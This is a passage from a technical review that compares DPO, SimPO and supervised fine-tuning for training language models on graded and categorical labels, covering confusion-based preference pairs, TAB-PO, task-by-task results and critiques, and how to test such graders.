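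Picking each pair's wrong grade at random covers every mistake, but half the pairs use grades 0 and 1, which the model rarely gives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes random wrong answers as easy examples that provide a weak training signal. Using the confusion table to pick wrong grades concentrates the pairs on the near miss. This raises the probability of the correct grade more than random choice does, but leaves serious mistakes slightly more likely.

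The distance rule reduces serious mistakes most and helps least with distinguishing a score of 2 from a 3. *Atla Selene Mini* used this rule on a scale from 1 to 5. If the true score was 2, the rejected score was 4 or 5. The trained judge's average correlation with reference scores on three tests was 0.648, compared with 0.468 for the untrained model. The paper didn't compare the rule with other ways of choosing the rejected score, so it's unclear whether the rule helped.

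Experts can list ambiguities that don't appear in a small held-out set, but their lists are limited. *LookAlike* (2025), on wrong answers for multiple-choice mathematics questions, notes the same limit in human-written alternatives and generates additional ones. When Fodeh and colleagues based all rejected outputs on experts' preferences, average F1 was 0.75 points lower on one task and 1.26 points lower on the other than with their confusion-based method.

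Choosing rejected grades from the model's own errors also brings DPO close to SFT. If the rejected grade is sampled from the model's current probabilities, DPO's average first update is exactly β/2 times the cross-entropy update. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate version of this result for any output when β is small, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. Confusion-based pairs therefore show where the model goes wrong, but not which mistakes are worse. Multiplying each count in the confusion table by the severity of that mistake would account for this. With equal steps between grades, this weighting would raise the share of pairs rejecting 0 or 1 from 10% to 20%.

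Making pairs only from messages the model got wrong is risky. Suppose the model can't distinguish certain grade 2 messages from grade 3 messages and labels them all 2. Only the grade 3 messages produce pairs, and every pair prefers 3 over 2, so training pushes the model to label all these messages 3.

Using the confusion table to choose rejected grades for correctly graded messages as well reduces this bias but may not remove it. Suppose grades 2 and 3 are equally common, and 75% of the pairs for grade 3 messages reject 2, but only 25% of the pairs for grade 2 messages reject 3. Then 3 is preferred in three quarters of the comparisons between them. For messages the model can't distinguish, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of 3 over 2 by 3 at β = 1, and by about 59,000 at β = 0.1. Choosing the rejected grades at random would leave those odds unchanged. The shift may correct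 a model that grades too low, but it can easily go too far.

The model's most likely error may also be a valid answer. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in product recommendation, where a customer may like an item without having clicked on it. NDCG was 0.0495 without DPO, 0.0491 when the rejected item was random, 0.0497 when it was the model's top wrong item and 0.0521 when it was chosen at random from the model's top 50. For grades, sampling the rejected grade from the confusion table instead of always using the most common error provides similar variety.

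### When only a few tokens differ

Many labelled outputs are records with several fields. A moderation model might return a grade, the person targeted and a quotation as evidence, along with field names and brackets. A correct record and an incorrect one may differ by only a single digit.

The text that two responses share before their first difference cancels out of DPO's loss. Identical tokens after that point do not cancel exactly, because they follow different text. Training therefore also changes the probabilities of brackets and field names, an effect Fodeh and colleagues call gradient dilution. In their two datasets, only 20.0% and 13.4% of the output tokens determine a label, quotation or link. When only the grade differs, putting it at the end of the record avoids most of the problem.

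Likelihood displacement can also affect a single token. The margin between two whole records can grow even while the correct digit becomes less likely.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, in the extreme case of a model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability from the chosen output to outputs made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the chosen output from the rejected one. For example, if "Severity: 3" is preferred to "Severity: 2", probability moves to a string of 3s. Real language models do take account of word order, so this result is an illustration rather than a prediction of how they will behave.

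One response is to leave shared tokens out of the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) did this with header and end-of-text tokens, after finding that including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a DPO loss that compares only a corrected passage with the original, but leaves a comparison with cross-entropy to future work.

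### TAB-PO

TAB-PO combines confusion-based pairs with extra training on uncertain tokens. Fodeh and colleagues tested it on two datasets, PV-Miner (messages between patients and clinicians) and SciERC (scientific texts). On PV-Miner, the model gives passages a broad code and a narrower sub-code, and quotes the passage as evidence. On SciERC, it finds terms, their types, the relations between them and mentions that refer to the same thing (coreference).

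To build the confusion table, they ran the SFT model on validation data. They matched a predicted record with a correct one if either record's quotation contained the other's, or if the two quotations shared at least 60% of their combined tokens. They then counted the label errors within matched records. When making a pair, they were more likely to alter a record whose label the model often confused, and they chose the replacement label according to how often the model made that error.

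These pairs made up 60% of the data. The other 40% came from ambiguities that experts had found while reviewing the annotations. The altered outputs keep a valid format and have four kinds of error:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | "Thank you for letting me know" gets the sub-code for signing off |
| Missing record | The record for "Best wishes" disappears |
| Extra record | "No worries" gets an additional label for social context |
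| Wrong link | "GraphParser is used for parsing" becomes "parsing is used for GraphParser" |

The loss adds a barrier to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

$G$ is the set of tokens in the chosen output whose current probability is below a threshold τ. If $G$ is empty, the barrier is zero. The main settings in the ablations were τ = 0.87, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5.

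For a single-token grade, the barrier is ordinary cross-entropy that stops applying once the correct grade reaches a probability of 0.87. In model A, DPO and the barrier would each raise grade 3's logit with a strength of 0.25 at the first step. Neither loss depends on the distance between grades.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

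| Measure | SFT | DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner, code | 77.4 | 76.8 | 81.9 |
| PV-Miner, sub-code | 72.6 | 73.0 | 78.9 |
| PV-Miner, quotation | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| SciERC, relations | 42.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| SciERC, coreference | 33.4 | 34.9 | 43.5 |

The paper's main result is a relative gain of 11.59% over SFT on SciERC, or about 6.4 F1 points, averaged over relations, coreference and term types. Term types alone improved by only 1.2 points.

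The SFT baseline used plain cross-entropy, so the result doesn't show that preference pairs are better than SFT with a loss that uses the label structure, such as hierarchical cross-entropy, which would have suited PV-Miner's codes and sub-codes. F1 also treats all wrong labels alike, so we can infer little about severe mistakes from the gains.

Fodeh and colleagues also did not include an SFT model with the same amount of additional training. Much of the benefit may come from further supervised training, since plain DPO hardly improved on SFT, while adding a form of cross-entropy brought large gains. In the ablations, which used Llama 3.2 3B, reducing λ to 0.1 lowered average F1 by about one point on both tasks. Raising it to 2 increased sub-code F1 from 78.1 to 80.8 but barely changed the SciERC scores.

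The threshold had a larger effect. At τ = 0.25, code F1 was 61.6, well below the same model's scores with SFT (75.1) and plain DPO (74.8). This is surprising, because a lower threshold makes the barrier cover fewer tokens, which should make it behave more like DPO. The low score may be because the barrier averages over the tokens it covers, so a low threshold puts its full weight on a few very unlikely tokens.

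### Adding cross-entropy on the chosen output

A simpler remedy applies cross-entropy to the whole chosen output:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the added cross-entropy term as a constraint that keeps the chosen output probable while DPO widens the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) both set α to 0.2, and the TeleChat report calls the term crucial for performance. *Atla Selene Mini* used an α of 1.

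The added term can outweigh DPO even when α is small. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the first step of training raises grade 3's logit in model A twice as much through the added term as through DPO.

Cho and colleagues found the method sensitive to α. In their analysis of a single pair, values of 0.01 and 0.1 didn't correct DPO's weakness, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from the reference. In single training runs with α = 1, the term raised scores on an instruction-following test from 25.3 to 26.0 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.7 to 73.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 27.5% to 26.9%.

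DPO-Positive (DPOP) instead adds a penalty only when the chosen output becomes less likely than under the reference model. Fodeh and colleagues measured DPOP's average F1 on SciERC relations at 44.2, close to DPO's 43.4 and far below TAB-PO's 50.7. Penalising a drop in the chosen output's probability apparently helped less than raising the probability of uncertain tokens.

When grades are ordered, the added term could use a soft target instead of the single correct grade. This would supply the distances between grades that the pairs leave out, but it would also make the combined method even more like supervised training.

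### The quality of chosen and rejected outputs

Pan and colleagues tested whether the better or the worse output in a pair matters more. For each prompt, they collected five responses, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model on different combinations. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 12.7.

| Chosen and rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
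|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best and second-best | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Second-best and worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Second-worst and worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

The quality of the chosen response had a larger effect than the quality gap within pairs. In another experiment, better chosen responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues also compared continued SFT on the best responses with DPO on the same chosen responses, using rejected responses from the current model. DPO scored 37.6 and SFT 35.8 on UltraFeedback prompts, and 19.0 and 18.7 on the others, so contrasting the responses added little.

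*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) paired the correct answer its model rated highest with the incorrect one it rated lowest. Accuracy on hard questions was 5.4% higher than with random pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Because both answers in each pair were selected differently, the gain may come from the higher-rated correct answers.

In a labelled dataset, the chosen grade is already the best possible output unless the annotation is wrong. Checking the labels is therefore likely to be more useful than a long search for rejected outputs. But the small effect of rejected responses in chat may not carry over to a scale with five grades. Pan and colleagues prove that, if chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO's optimum is

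$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

How often an output is rejected has little effect on this optimum if the output is almost never chosen. Among messages that resemble the bus threat, grade 0 is almost never chosen, but grades 2 and 3 both often are, so how often each of those two is rejected can change the answer.

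## Comparisons on the same task

### Emotion intensity and pronunciation

The emotion competition entry compares SFT, DPO and SimPO on graded labels. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rate five emotions in short English texts from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The SFT model learned to write all five scores. DPO and SimPO each continued training from that model, using 15 preference pairs per training text. The rejected output had one wrong score in about 64% of the pairs and two or more in the rest. Each wrong score was random, so the pairs carried no information about how far a wrong score was from the correct one.

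| Training | Intensity, all scores pooled | Intensity, average over emotions | Emotion present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.845 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
| DPO | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| SimPO | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
| SFT with comparisons between texts | 0.828 | 0.805 | 0.819 |

The first two columns are Pearson correlations, and the last is an F1 score. The first column is the paper's main measure, macro correlation. Li and colleagues describe DPO's effect on intensity as significant and positive, but the gain is 0.001, which is no evidence of a benefit.

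They also found that over 90% of DPO's errors on sadness were off by only one level. If all four levels were equally common, random errors would be off by one level about half the time, so the model had learned something about the order of the levels. But they don't give the same figure for SFT, which may have made equally mild errors.

SimPO did much worse, mainly because its outputs often didn't follow the required format, so the software couldn't read the scores. Li and colleagues conclude that a reference model is crucial for stable preference training. That is plausible, but they didn't try SimPO with an added SFT loss, which might also have preserved the format.

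One of the SimPO results is also doubtful. SimPO's scores for the five emotions are 0.700, 0.737, 0.827, 0.832 and 0.607 in both test tables, although one table reports F1 and the other correlation. The two measures are very unlikely to agree to three decimals on every emotion, so at least one row is probably a copying error. This affects the paper's claim that SimPO was best at detecting joy and sadness. If the scores belong to the intensity task, SimPO was worse than SFT on every emotion there, and its detection scores are unknown.

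The last row of the table shows another way to use contrast. The model saw two texts, described which had more of an emotion, and then scored both. At test time it compared each new text with several random training texts and took the most frequent score. This did worse than plain SFT on both tasks, although it had come first at detecting emotions on the 116-text development set. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small size of that set, and other comparisons on small samples may be unreliable for the same reason.

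The second graded task is pronunciation. In *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts speech, on 2,500 recordings of Chinese speakers reading English. Five experts had scored the recordings, and the model learned to predict scores from 0 to 10 for sounds, words and sentences. Wang and colleagues compared plain SFT with SimPO plus cross-entropy. They added the cross-entropy because SimPO alone sometimes made the model depart from the prompt's instructions, much as it had in the emotion experiment.

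They made the pairs by shifting scores at random by two to four points. The pairs therefore contained no near misses of one point.

Preference training gave almost the same results as SFT. Of eight correlations with the experts' scores, two rose by 0.01, three fell by 0.01 to 0.03 and three did not change. The paper reports a slight improvement on individual sounds, but its table shows 0.38 for both methods. In a separate experiment with one model per score, preference training lowered the correlation for word accuracy from 0.62 to 0.60 and raised it for sentence accuracy from 0.74 to 0.76. The table labels this training DPO, although the paper describes only SimPO.

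The settings make a large difference between the methods unlikely. Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.1, far below the 2.0 to 2.5 that SimPO's developers recommend, and gave cross-entropy a weight of 0.1. If the cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, as is usual, it initially raises the probability of the chosen output about twice as strongly as the SimPO term does. The experiment therefore mostly compares SFT with a slightly modified version of SFT.

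More labelled data had a much larger effect. Adding 18,000 recordings from a private collection to the training data for plain SFT raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.76 for sentence accuracy and from 0.74 to 0.80 for fluency.

### Extreme speech and paraphrases

The remaining label comparisons use unordered categories or yes-or-no answers, so they can show whether DPO trains a good classifier but not whether it makes errors less severe.

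Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, sorted Indian social media posts into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. They treated these categories as unordered, although the categories arguably differ in severity. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,156 posts to answer with a single digit. They used another 790 posts for DPO, with the annotated class as the chosen output and the model's most probable wrong class as the rejected one.

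Macro F1 on 987 test posts was 69.5 with SFT and 68.4 after DPO. The largest change was on exclusionary speech, the hardest class, where F1 fell from 52.4 to 50.2. These are small differences from single runs, so they don't establish that DPO did harm. But DPO brought no gain even though it had a quarter more labelled posts than SFT. Further supervised fine-tuning on the extra posts would have shown whether they could still improve the SFT model.

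An experiment on paraphrases contradicts Mahajan and Rangaswamy's suggestion that DPO is designed for style and preferences rather than for telling classes apart. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They used about 283,000 pairs for training and measured accuracy on another 40,430.

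| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 89.87% |
| DPO without SFT | 89.46% |
| Three epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

DPO learned the task from scratch almost as well as SFT did. The mathematics explains why. With only two labels, cross-entropy depends on the gap between their logits:

$$-\log p_w=-\log\sigma(z_w-z_l)$$

The DPO loss in the paper has no reference model, so it becomes

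$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)\big)$$

At β = 1 the two losses are identical. Feng and Yang used β = 0.2, which is the same as dividing the logits by five before computing cross-entropy. A reference model would add a fixed offset for each example, but no information about the labels. When there are only two possible answers, the chosen one determines the rejected one, so a preference pair contains the same information as the label.

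SFT followed by DPO scored highest, 0.18 percentage points above SFT alone, or about 73 more correct answers. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best epoch using the same data on which they report results, so they rightly treat the ranking as descriptive.

Other choices affected accuracy more. After three epochs, updating all the weights gave an accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the best version of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In another experiment, using ten times as much training data raised accuracy from 83.9% to 88.7%.

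### Polarisation: labels, reasoning and two kinds of error

Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, trained models to decide whether an English social media post is polarising. Some models gave only the answer, 0 or 1. Others first wrote a short record of the group the post targets, the type of claim and signs such as vilification or dehumanisation.

On a development set of 160 posts, DPO raised the macro F1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.738 to 0.789, though the number of correct answers rose only from 125 to 128. The model found 46 of the 59 polarising posts instead of 30, but wrongly flagged 13 more that were not polarising. On the official test the system scored 0.766, below the organisers' baseline of 0.780.

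After the competition, Gupta and colleagues compared Qwen models on the 1,452 test posts:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, SFT | 79.2% | 0.781 |
| Label only, SFT then DPO | 72.0% | 0.699 |
| Reasoning, SFT for 3 epochs | 79.3% | 0.771 |
| Reasoning, SFT for 10 epochs | 79.7% | 0.780 |
| Reasoning, SFT then DPO | 80.2% | 0.789 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that reasoning is valuable because it makes DPO work. But they trained the label-only model on pairs in the reasoning format, which it had never learned to write, so its fall to 0.699 is weak evidence about DPO on labels. They didn't run the natural test, which would have used pairs that prefer the digit 1 to 0 or the reverse.

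DPO's gain with reasoning is also smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the final score of 0.789 with 0.771 for the SFT model trained for three epochs, but DPO started from the model trained for ten epochs, which scored 0.780. The gain from DPO is therefore about 0.009, or eight fewer errors.

The precision and recall figures in their comparison are unreliable. For label-only SFT, they imply an accuracy of about 84% rather than 79.2%. For the reasoning model with DPO, they match the errors of the SFT model before DPO. Only the accuracy and macro F1 columns allow a fair comparison.

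In this study, Gupta and colleagues also tried to build into the pairs their view that a missed polarising post is worse than a false alarm. They ranked a correct output first, a false alarm second and a miss last. But the order of the two errors can't affect any pair, because a wrong answer to a polarising post is always a miss and a wrong answer to a harmless post is always a false alarm. The number of pairs from each class can shift the balance between misses and false alarms.

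The amount of preference data changed the balance considerably:

| Training | Missed posts | False alarms | All errors | Cost if a miss counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 158 | 137 | 295 | 453 |
| DPO, 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 | 419 |
| DPO, 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 | 402 |

Gupta and colleagues treat the run with 721 pairs as a failure caused by noisy data, because its macro F1 fell to 0.764. But it may be the best of the three runs by their own view of how serious each type of error is. Its weighted error total is the lowest whenever a miss is more than about 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

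Preference training may not be necessary to trade misses for false alarms, though. Lowering the probability at which the SFT model flags a post would also do this, but the study doesn't include that comparison. It did test a supervised loss that gave polarising posts 1.5 times the weight of harmless ones, a simple way to make SFT penalise misses more than false alarms. The paper reports that this did no better than ordinary SFT but gives no separate scores for it.

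The highest score came from Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, which reached 0.810 with SFT and 0.816 with DPO on 299 filtered pairs. The DPO score is the best from nine values of β, all compared on the test set. Three of the nine scored below SFT, contrary to the paper's claim that all of them beat it, and the average of the nine was only 0.002 above SFT. DPO also did worse with longer training in an earlier experiment with 260 pairs, where macro F1 was 0.801 after two epochs and 0.651 after ten.

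### Clinical triage

The best evidence for DPO on labels comes from medicine. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, then continued training them with DPO. All the labels in their classification and triage tasks were binary, and the rejected output was the other label.

One task used an explicit rule that a patient had a urinary tract infection if the description included both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases and physicians edited them. The other two tasks used real messages from patients at Stanford clinics. In one, the model decided whether a message was urgent, and in the other, whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it. One physician had labelled the messages, and the study left out ambiguous ones. The table gives F1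 scores on 200 test items per task.

| Task | Model | Before training | SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Urinary infection | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Who should answer | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Who should answer | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Urgency | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgency | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

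DPO improved three of the four triage results by a large amount, with reported p-values below 0.001. The abstract and the results section give different SFT scores for Mistral on deciding who should answer, so DPO's gain there was either 0.14 or 0.08, but the three improvements are large with either figure. DPO did not improve results on the rule-based task, where SFT had left little room for improvement.

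Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches word associations, while DPO leads to deeper comprehension because the model sees both good and bad examples. This explanation is hard to accept for triage, where the labels were binary. The label "physician" already rules out "assistant", so the rejected answers gave DPO no information that SFT lacked.

A simpler explanation is that Llama had not learned all it could from the labels during SFT. SFT on about 1,300 messages raised its score for who should answer by only 0.03 and lowered its score for urgency. With DPO, the model then learned a usable pattern from the same labels. This is an advantage for someone using that training setup, but the model might also have learned the pattern with more or better-tuned SFT. The study did not train a model with additional SFT in place of DPO.

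DPO also helped with tasks that require longer answers. On open-ended medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 36% for Llama and from 33% to 40% for Mistral. Here the rejected output was a random wrong option from the original multiple-choice question, so the pairs did add information. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

### Controls for extra training

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with continued SFT on models that solve reasoning problems with the help of a formal logic solver. DPO scored higher on two of the four measures and continued SFT on the other two. DPO made the models somewhat more reliable but hardly extended what they could solve. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the SFT model solved another 8.

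Given this result, the preference loss may not explain all of the clinical gains. The evidence is inconclusive because solving a logic problem takes many steps, while assigning a triage label takes one.

Model size can also change the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ* (2026) compares several methods on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs, SFT solved 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. At 7 billion, the order was reversed. SimPO improved on the starting model by 10.0 percentage points, DPO by 8.0 and SFT by 0.6. SimPO's failure on emotion scores therefore doesn't imply that it will fail on every task.

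In the same experiments, the three SimPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters differed only in random seed, yet they solved between 36.9% and 41.1% of the problems. Given this variation, the one-point loss on extreme speech and the smaller gains on paraphrases and emotion cannot be attributed to the method without repeated runs.

### When supervision is unreliable

All these comparisons assume the labels are mostly right. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examined training with unreliable labels. A small model wrote the answers for SFT, and a classifier built on the same small model chose between pairs of outputs for DPO. A larger model then learned from both. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

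SFT was fairly robust to errors in the training answers, since the larger model became more accurate than those answers. Applying DPO after SFT improved accuracy little or not at all. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, the larger model's accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a trade-off in setting β. A small β lets the model move far enough from the SFT model to learn the mistakes in the comparisons. A large β prevents this, but also prevents the large changes needed to correct errors from SFT. Three variants of DPO designed for noisy preferences did little better, perhaps because they assume random errors, while a weak supervisor makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly.

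Their alternative uses the comparisons to correct the training answers. It splits the data in half and trains a model on each half. Each model proposes answers for the half it hasn't seen, and the supervisor compares each proposal with the existing answer. The best-supported proposals replace up to 15% of the answers, and a new model trains on the corrected data. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy reached 38.5% after three rounds and 37.9% after four. Replacing answers without the comparisons made the models worse, so the supervisor's comparisons were useful even though they were unreliable.

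A study in which people wrote and compared answers under time pressure gave a similar result. The model kept improving over two rounds of correction, while with DPO at a small β it improved at first and then levelled off.

For graded labels, this suggests showing annotators the model's proposed grade beside the existing one and correcting the label where they prefer the proposal. Ye and colleagues tested only written answers, but the reason to do this for labels is simple. If an annotator has given grade 2 to a message that deserves 3, SFT trains on the wrong grade. DPO learns the same error, because every pair made from that label that contains both grades ranks 2 above 3.

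Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama models on pairs in which even the chosen answer came from a weaker model. The table shows average scores over eight standard tests.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

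SFT trained the models to imitate answers worse than their own, while DPO trained them on the difference between two weak answers. In a larger experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu was trained to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on a dataset built with much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements.

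The two studies differ in how reliable the comparisons were. Geng and colleagues always preferred the larger model's answer, a rule that agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. Ye and colleagues also found that DPO helped when the comparisons were perfect, even if the SFT answers contained errors. DPO can therefore work with poor answers, as long as enough of the comparisons are correct.

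Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for binary labels, in which a simple classifier learns to prefer the labels of one imperfect source to those of a worse one. Where the sources agree, their contributions to the loss cancel, so the classifier learns only from disagreements. Suppose the sources are wrong on 30% and 40% of items and their errors are independent. They disagree on 46% of items, and the better source is right on 61% of those. Training on these disagreements can improve a classifier that is already more accurate than both sources, if the sources' errors don't reinforce its own and training stops in time.

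Here, a pair of labels contains more information than a single label. A moderation team could train on such pairs when it has grades from experienced and inexperienced annotators but no trusted answers. Nobody appears to have tested this on an ordered scale, and an experiment by Geng and colleagues shows a risk. They wanted a model to write more section headings. It wrote 5.9 per answer before training and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1.

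The model had learned to produce more rather than to produce three. That is useful if more is always better, but a grade has a correct value, and a grader trained mostly on pairs where the higher grade is preferred could overshoot in the same way.

### The missing comparison with a structured loss

Searches found no study that compares DPO or SimPO with a structured supervised loss by training on the same graded data. They did not specifically cover essay scoring or judge models, so such a study may exist in those areas. The table shows what the label comparisons above lack.

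| Task | Graded labels | Distance in the pairs or loss | Structured supervised loss | Continued-SFT control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion intensity | yes | no | no | no |
| Pronunciation | yes | only a two-point minimum | no | no |
| Extreme speech | no | no | no | no |
| Polarisation | no | no | class weights only | no |
| Paraphrases | no | no | no | one extra epoch |
| Clinical triage | no | no | no | no |

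Related papers each fill some of the gaps. TAB-PO uses confusion-based pairs but compares only against plain SFT, while TRACT and REAL use distance in their losses but have no DPO baseline. Afsharrad and colleagues come closest with ordinal losses for preference strength, but they tested these only on reward models and wrote out the DPO version without testing it.

The evidence on graded labels is therefore limited. DPO with random wrong scores as the rejected answers matched plain SFT on emotion intensity, and SimPO did worse. SimPO combined with cross-entropy roughly matched plain SFT on pronunciation. In experiments with other models and data, structured losses often did better than plain cross-entropy, sometimes by a wide margin.

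It is reasonable to infer that a structured loss would beat DPO on the same grades, because it uses the distances between grades, which the preference pairs in these studies didn't contain. But subtracting one study's gain from another's would not reliably measure the difference between the methods, because the studies differ in their tasks, starting scores and ways of computing the final score.

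The results also don't show how DPO would do if it received the same distances. In theory, DPO can reach the same probabilities as a soft target if it is given suitable preference shares. If DPO still did worse in practice, the cause would be the training method, whereas equal performance would mean that the advantage of structured losses comes from the information they use.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same SFT model further in four ways: plain cross-entropy, a distance-based soft target, DPO on random wrong grades, and DPO on preference shares computed from the same distances. All four would need the same labelled messages, similar tuning effort, several random seeds and the same rule for turning probabilities into a grade. Comparing the two runs that use distances would show whether the form of the loss matters, and comparing the two DPO runs would show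 what the distances add.

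## Testing a model trained on graded labels

A test should first check that the model returns valid grades. It can then cover which grades the model confuses, how large its errors are, whether its probabilities are accurate, and whether its answers change when someone renames or reorders the labels. The order matters because an early fault can distort later results. For example, if a model fails to answer the hardest messages and the software skips them, the model looks more accurate than it is.

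### Valid outputs and training logs

The first step is to let the model write freely and count the outputs that software can read as a grade. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, did this for a model that sorts children arriving at a Korean emergency department into five levels of urgency. Their software accepted only whole numbers from 1 to 5, and rejected 2.3% of the outputs before training and 0.01% afterwards. They left these out of the accuracy figures and reported their share separately. That makes no difference at 0.01%, but if a few per cent are invalid, it is safer to count them as errors.

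Many invalid outputs after SFT suggest that the model was trained too little or that the prompts used in training and testing differ. If invalid outputs become more common during preference training, the loss is probably moving probability away from the labels, which may be why SimPO lost the required format in the emotion experiment. If the software reads only the probabilities of the five grade tokens, one should check their sum before rescaling it to one.

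The training log should also include the total probability on valid labels. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training program, the standard log includes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, the margin and the reward accuracy. It doesn't include the total, so someone has to add it. If the grade is part of a longer record, the log should also include the probability of the grade itself, because the standard log-probability covers every token in the chosen output.

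| Margin | Chosen label | All valid labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | stay near 1 | training is working |
| rises | falls | stay near 1 | probability is moving to another grade |
| rises | falls | fall | probability is leaving the scale |

The margin alone looks equally good in all three rows. The second and third rows are forms of likelihood displacement. These figures are most useful when measured on held-out messages and logged separately for each true grade, since an overall average can hide a fall in a rare grade.

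### Confusions and the size of errors

In the invented results below, models C and D each grade 100 messages, 20 from each grade. Each cell gives C's count, then D's.

| True grade | Answered 0 | Answered 1 | Answered 2 | Answered 3 | Answered 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 / 17 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 3 / 3 | 14 / 14 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 14 / 14 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
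| 3 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 14 / 14 | 2 / 0 |
| 4 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 16 / 16 |

Models C and D are both right 75% of the time, and they get the same number right in every grade. But the mean absolute error is 0.26 for C and 0.48 for D. If a platform allows messages that the model grades 0 or 1, C lets through one of the 40 messages whose true grade is 3 or 4, and D lets through nine.

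Distant errors like D's suggest that training treated all mistakes alike, or that some of the labels are wrong. Reading the nine messages is the quickest way to find out. If the model gives one grade too often, that grade may have been the preferred answer in too many training pairs, or a shared offset may favour it. If it confuses two neighbouring grades in both directions, the soft target may be too flat, or the guidelines may not separate the two grades clearly.

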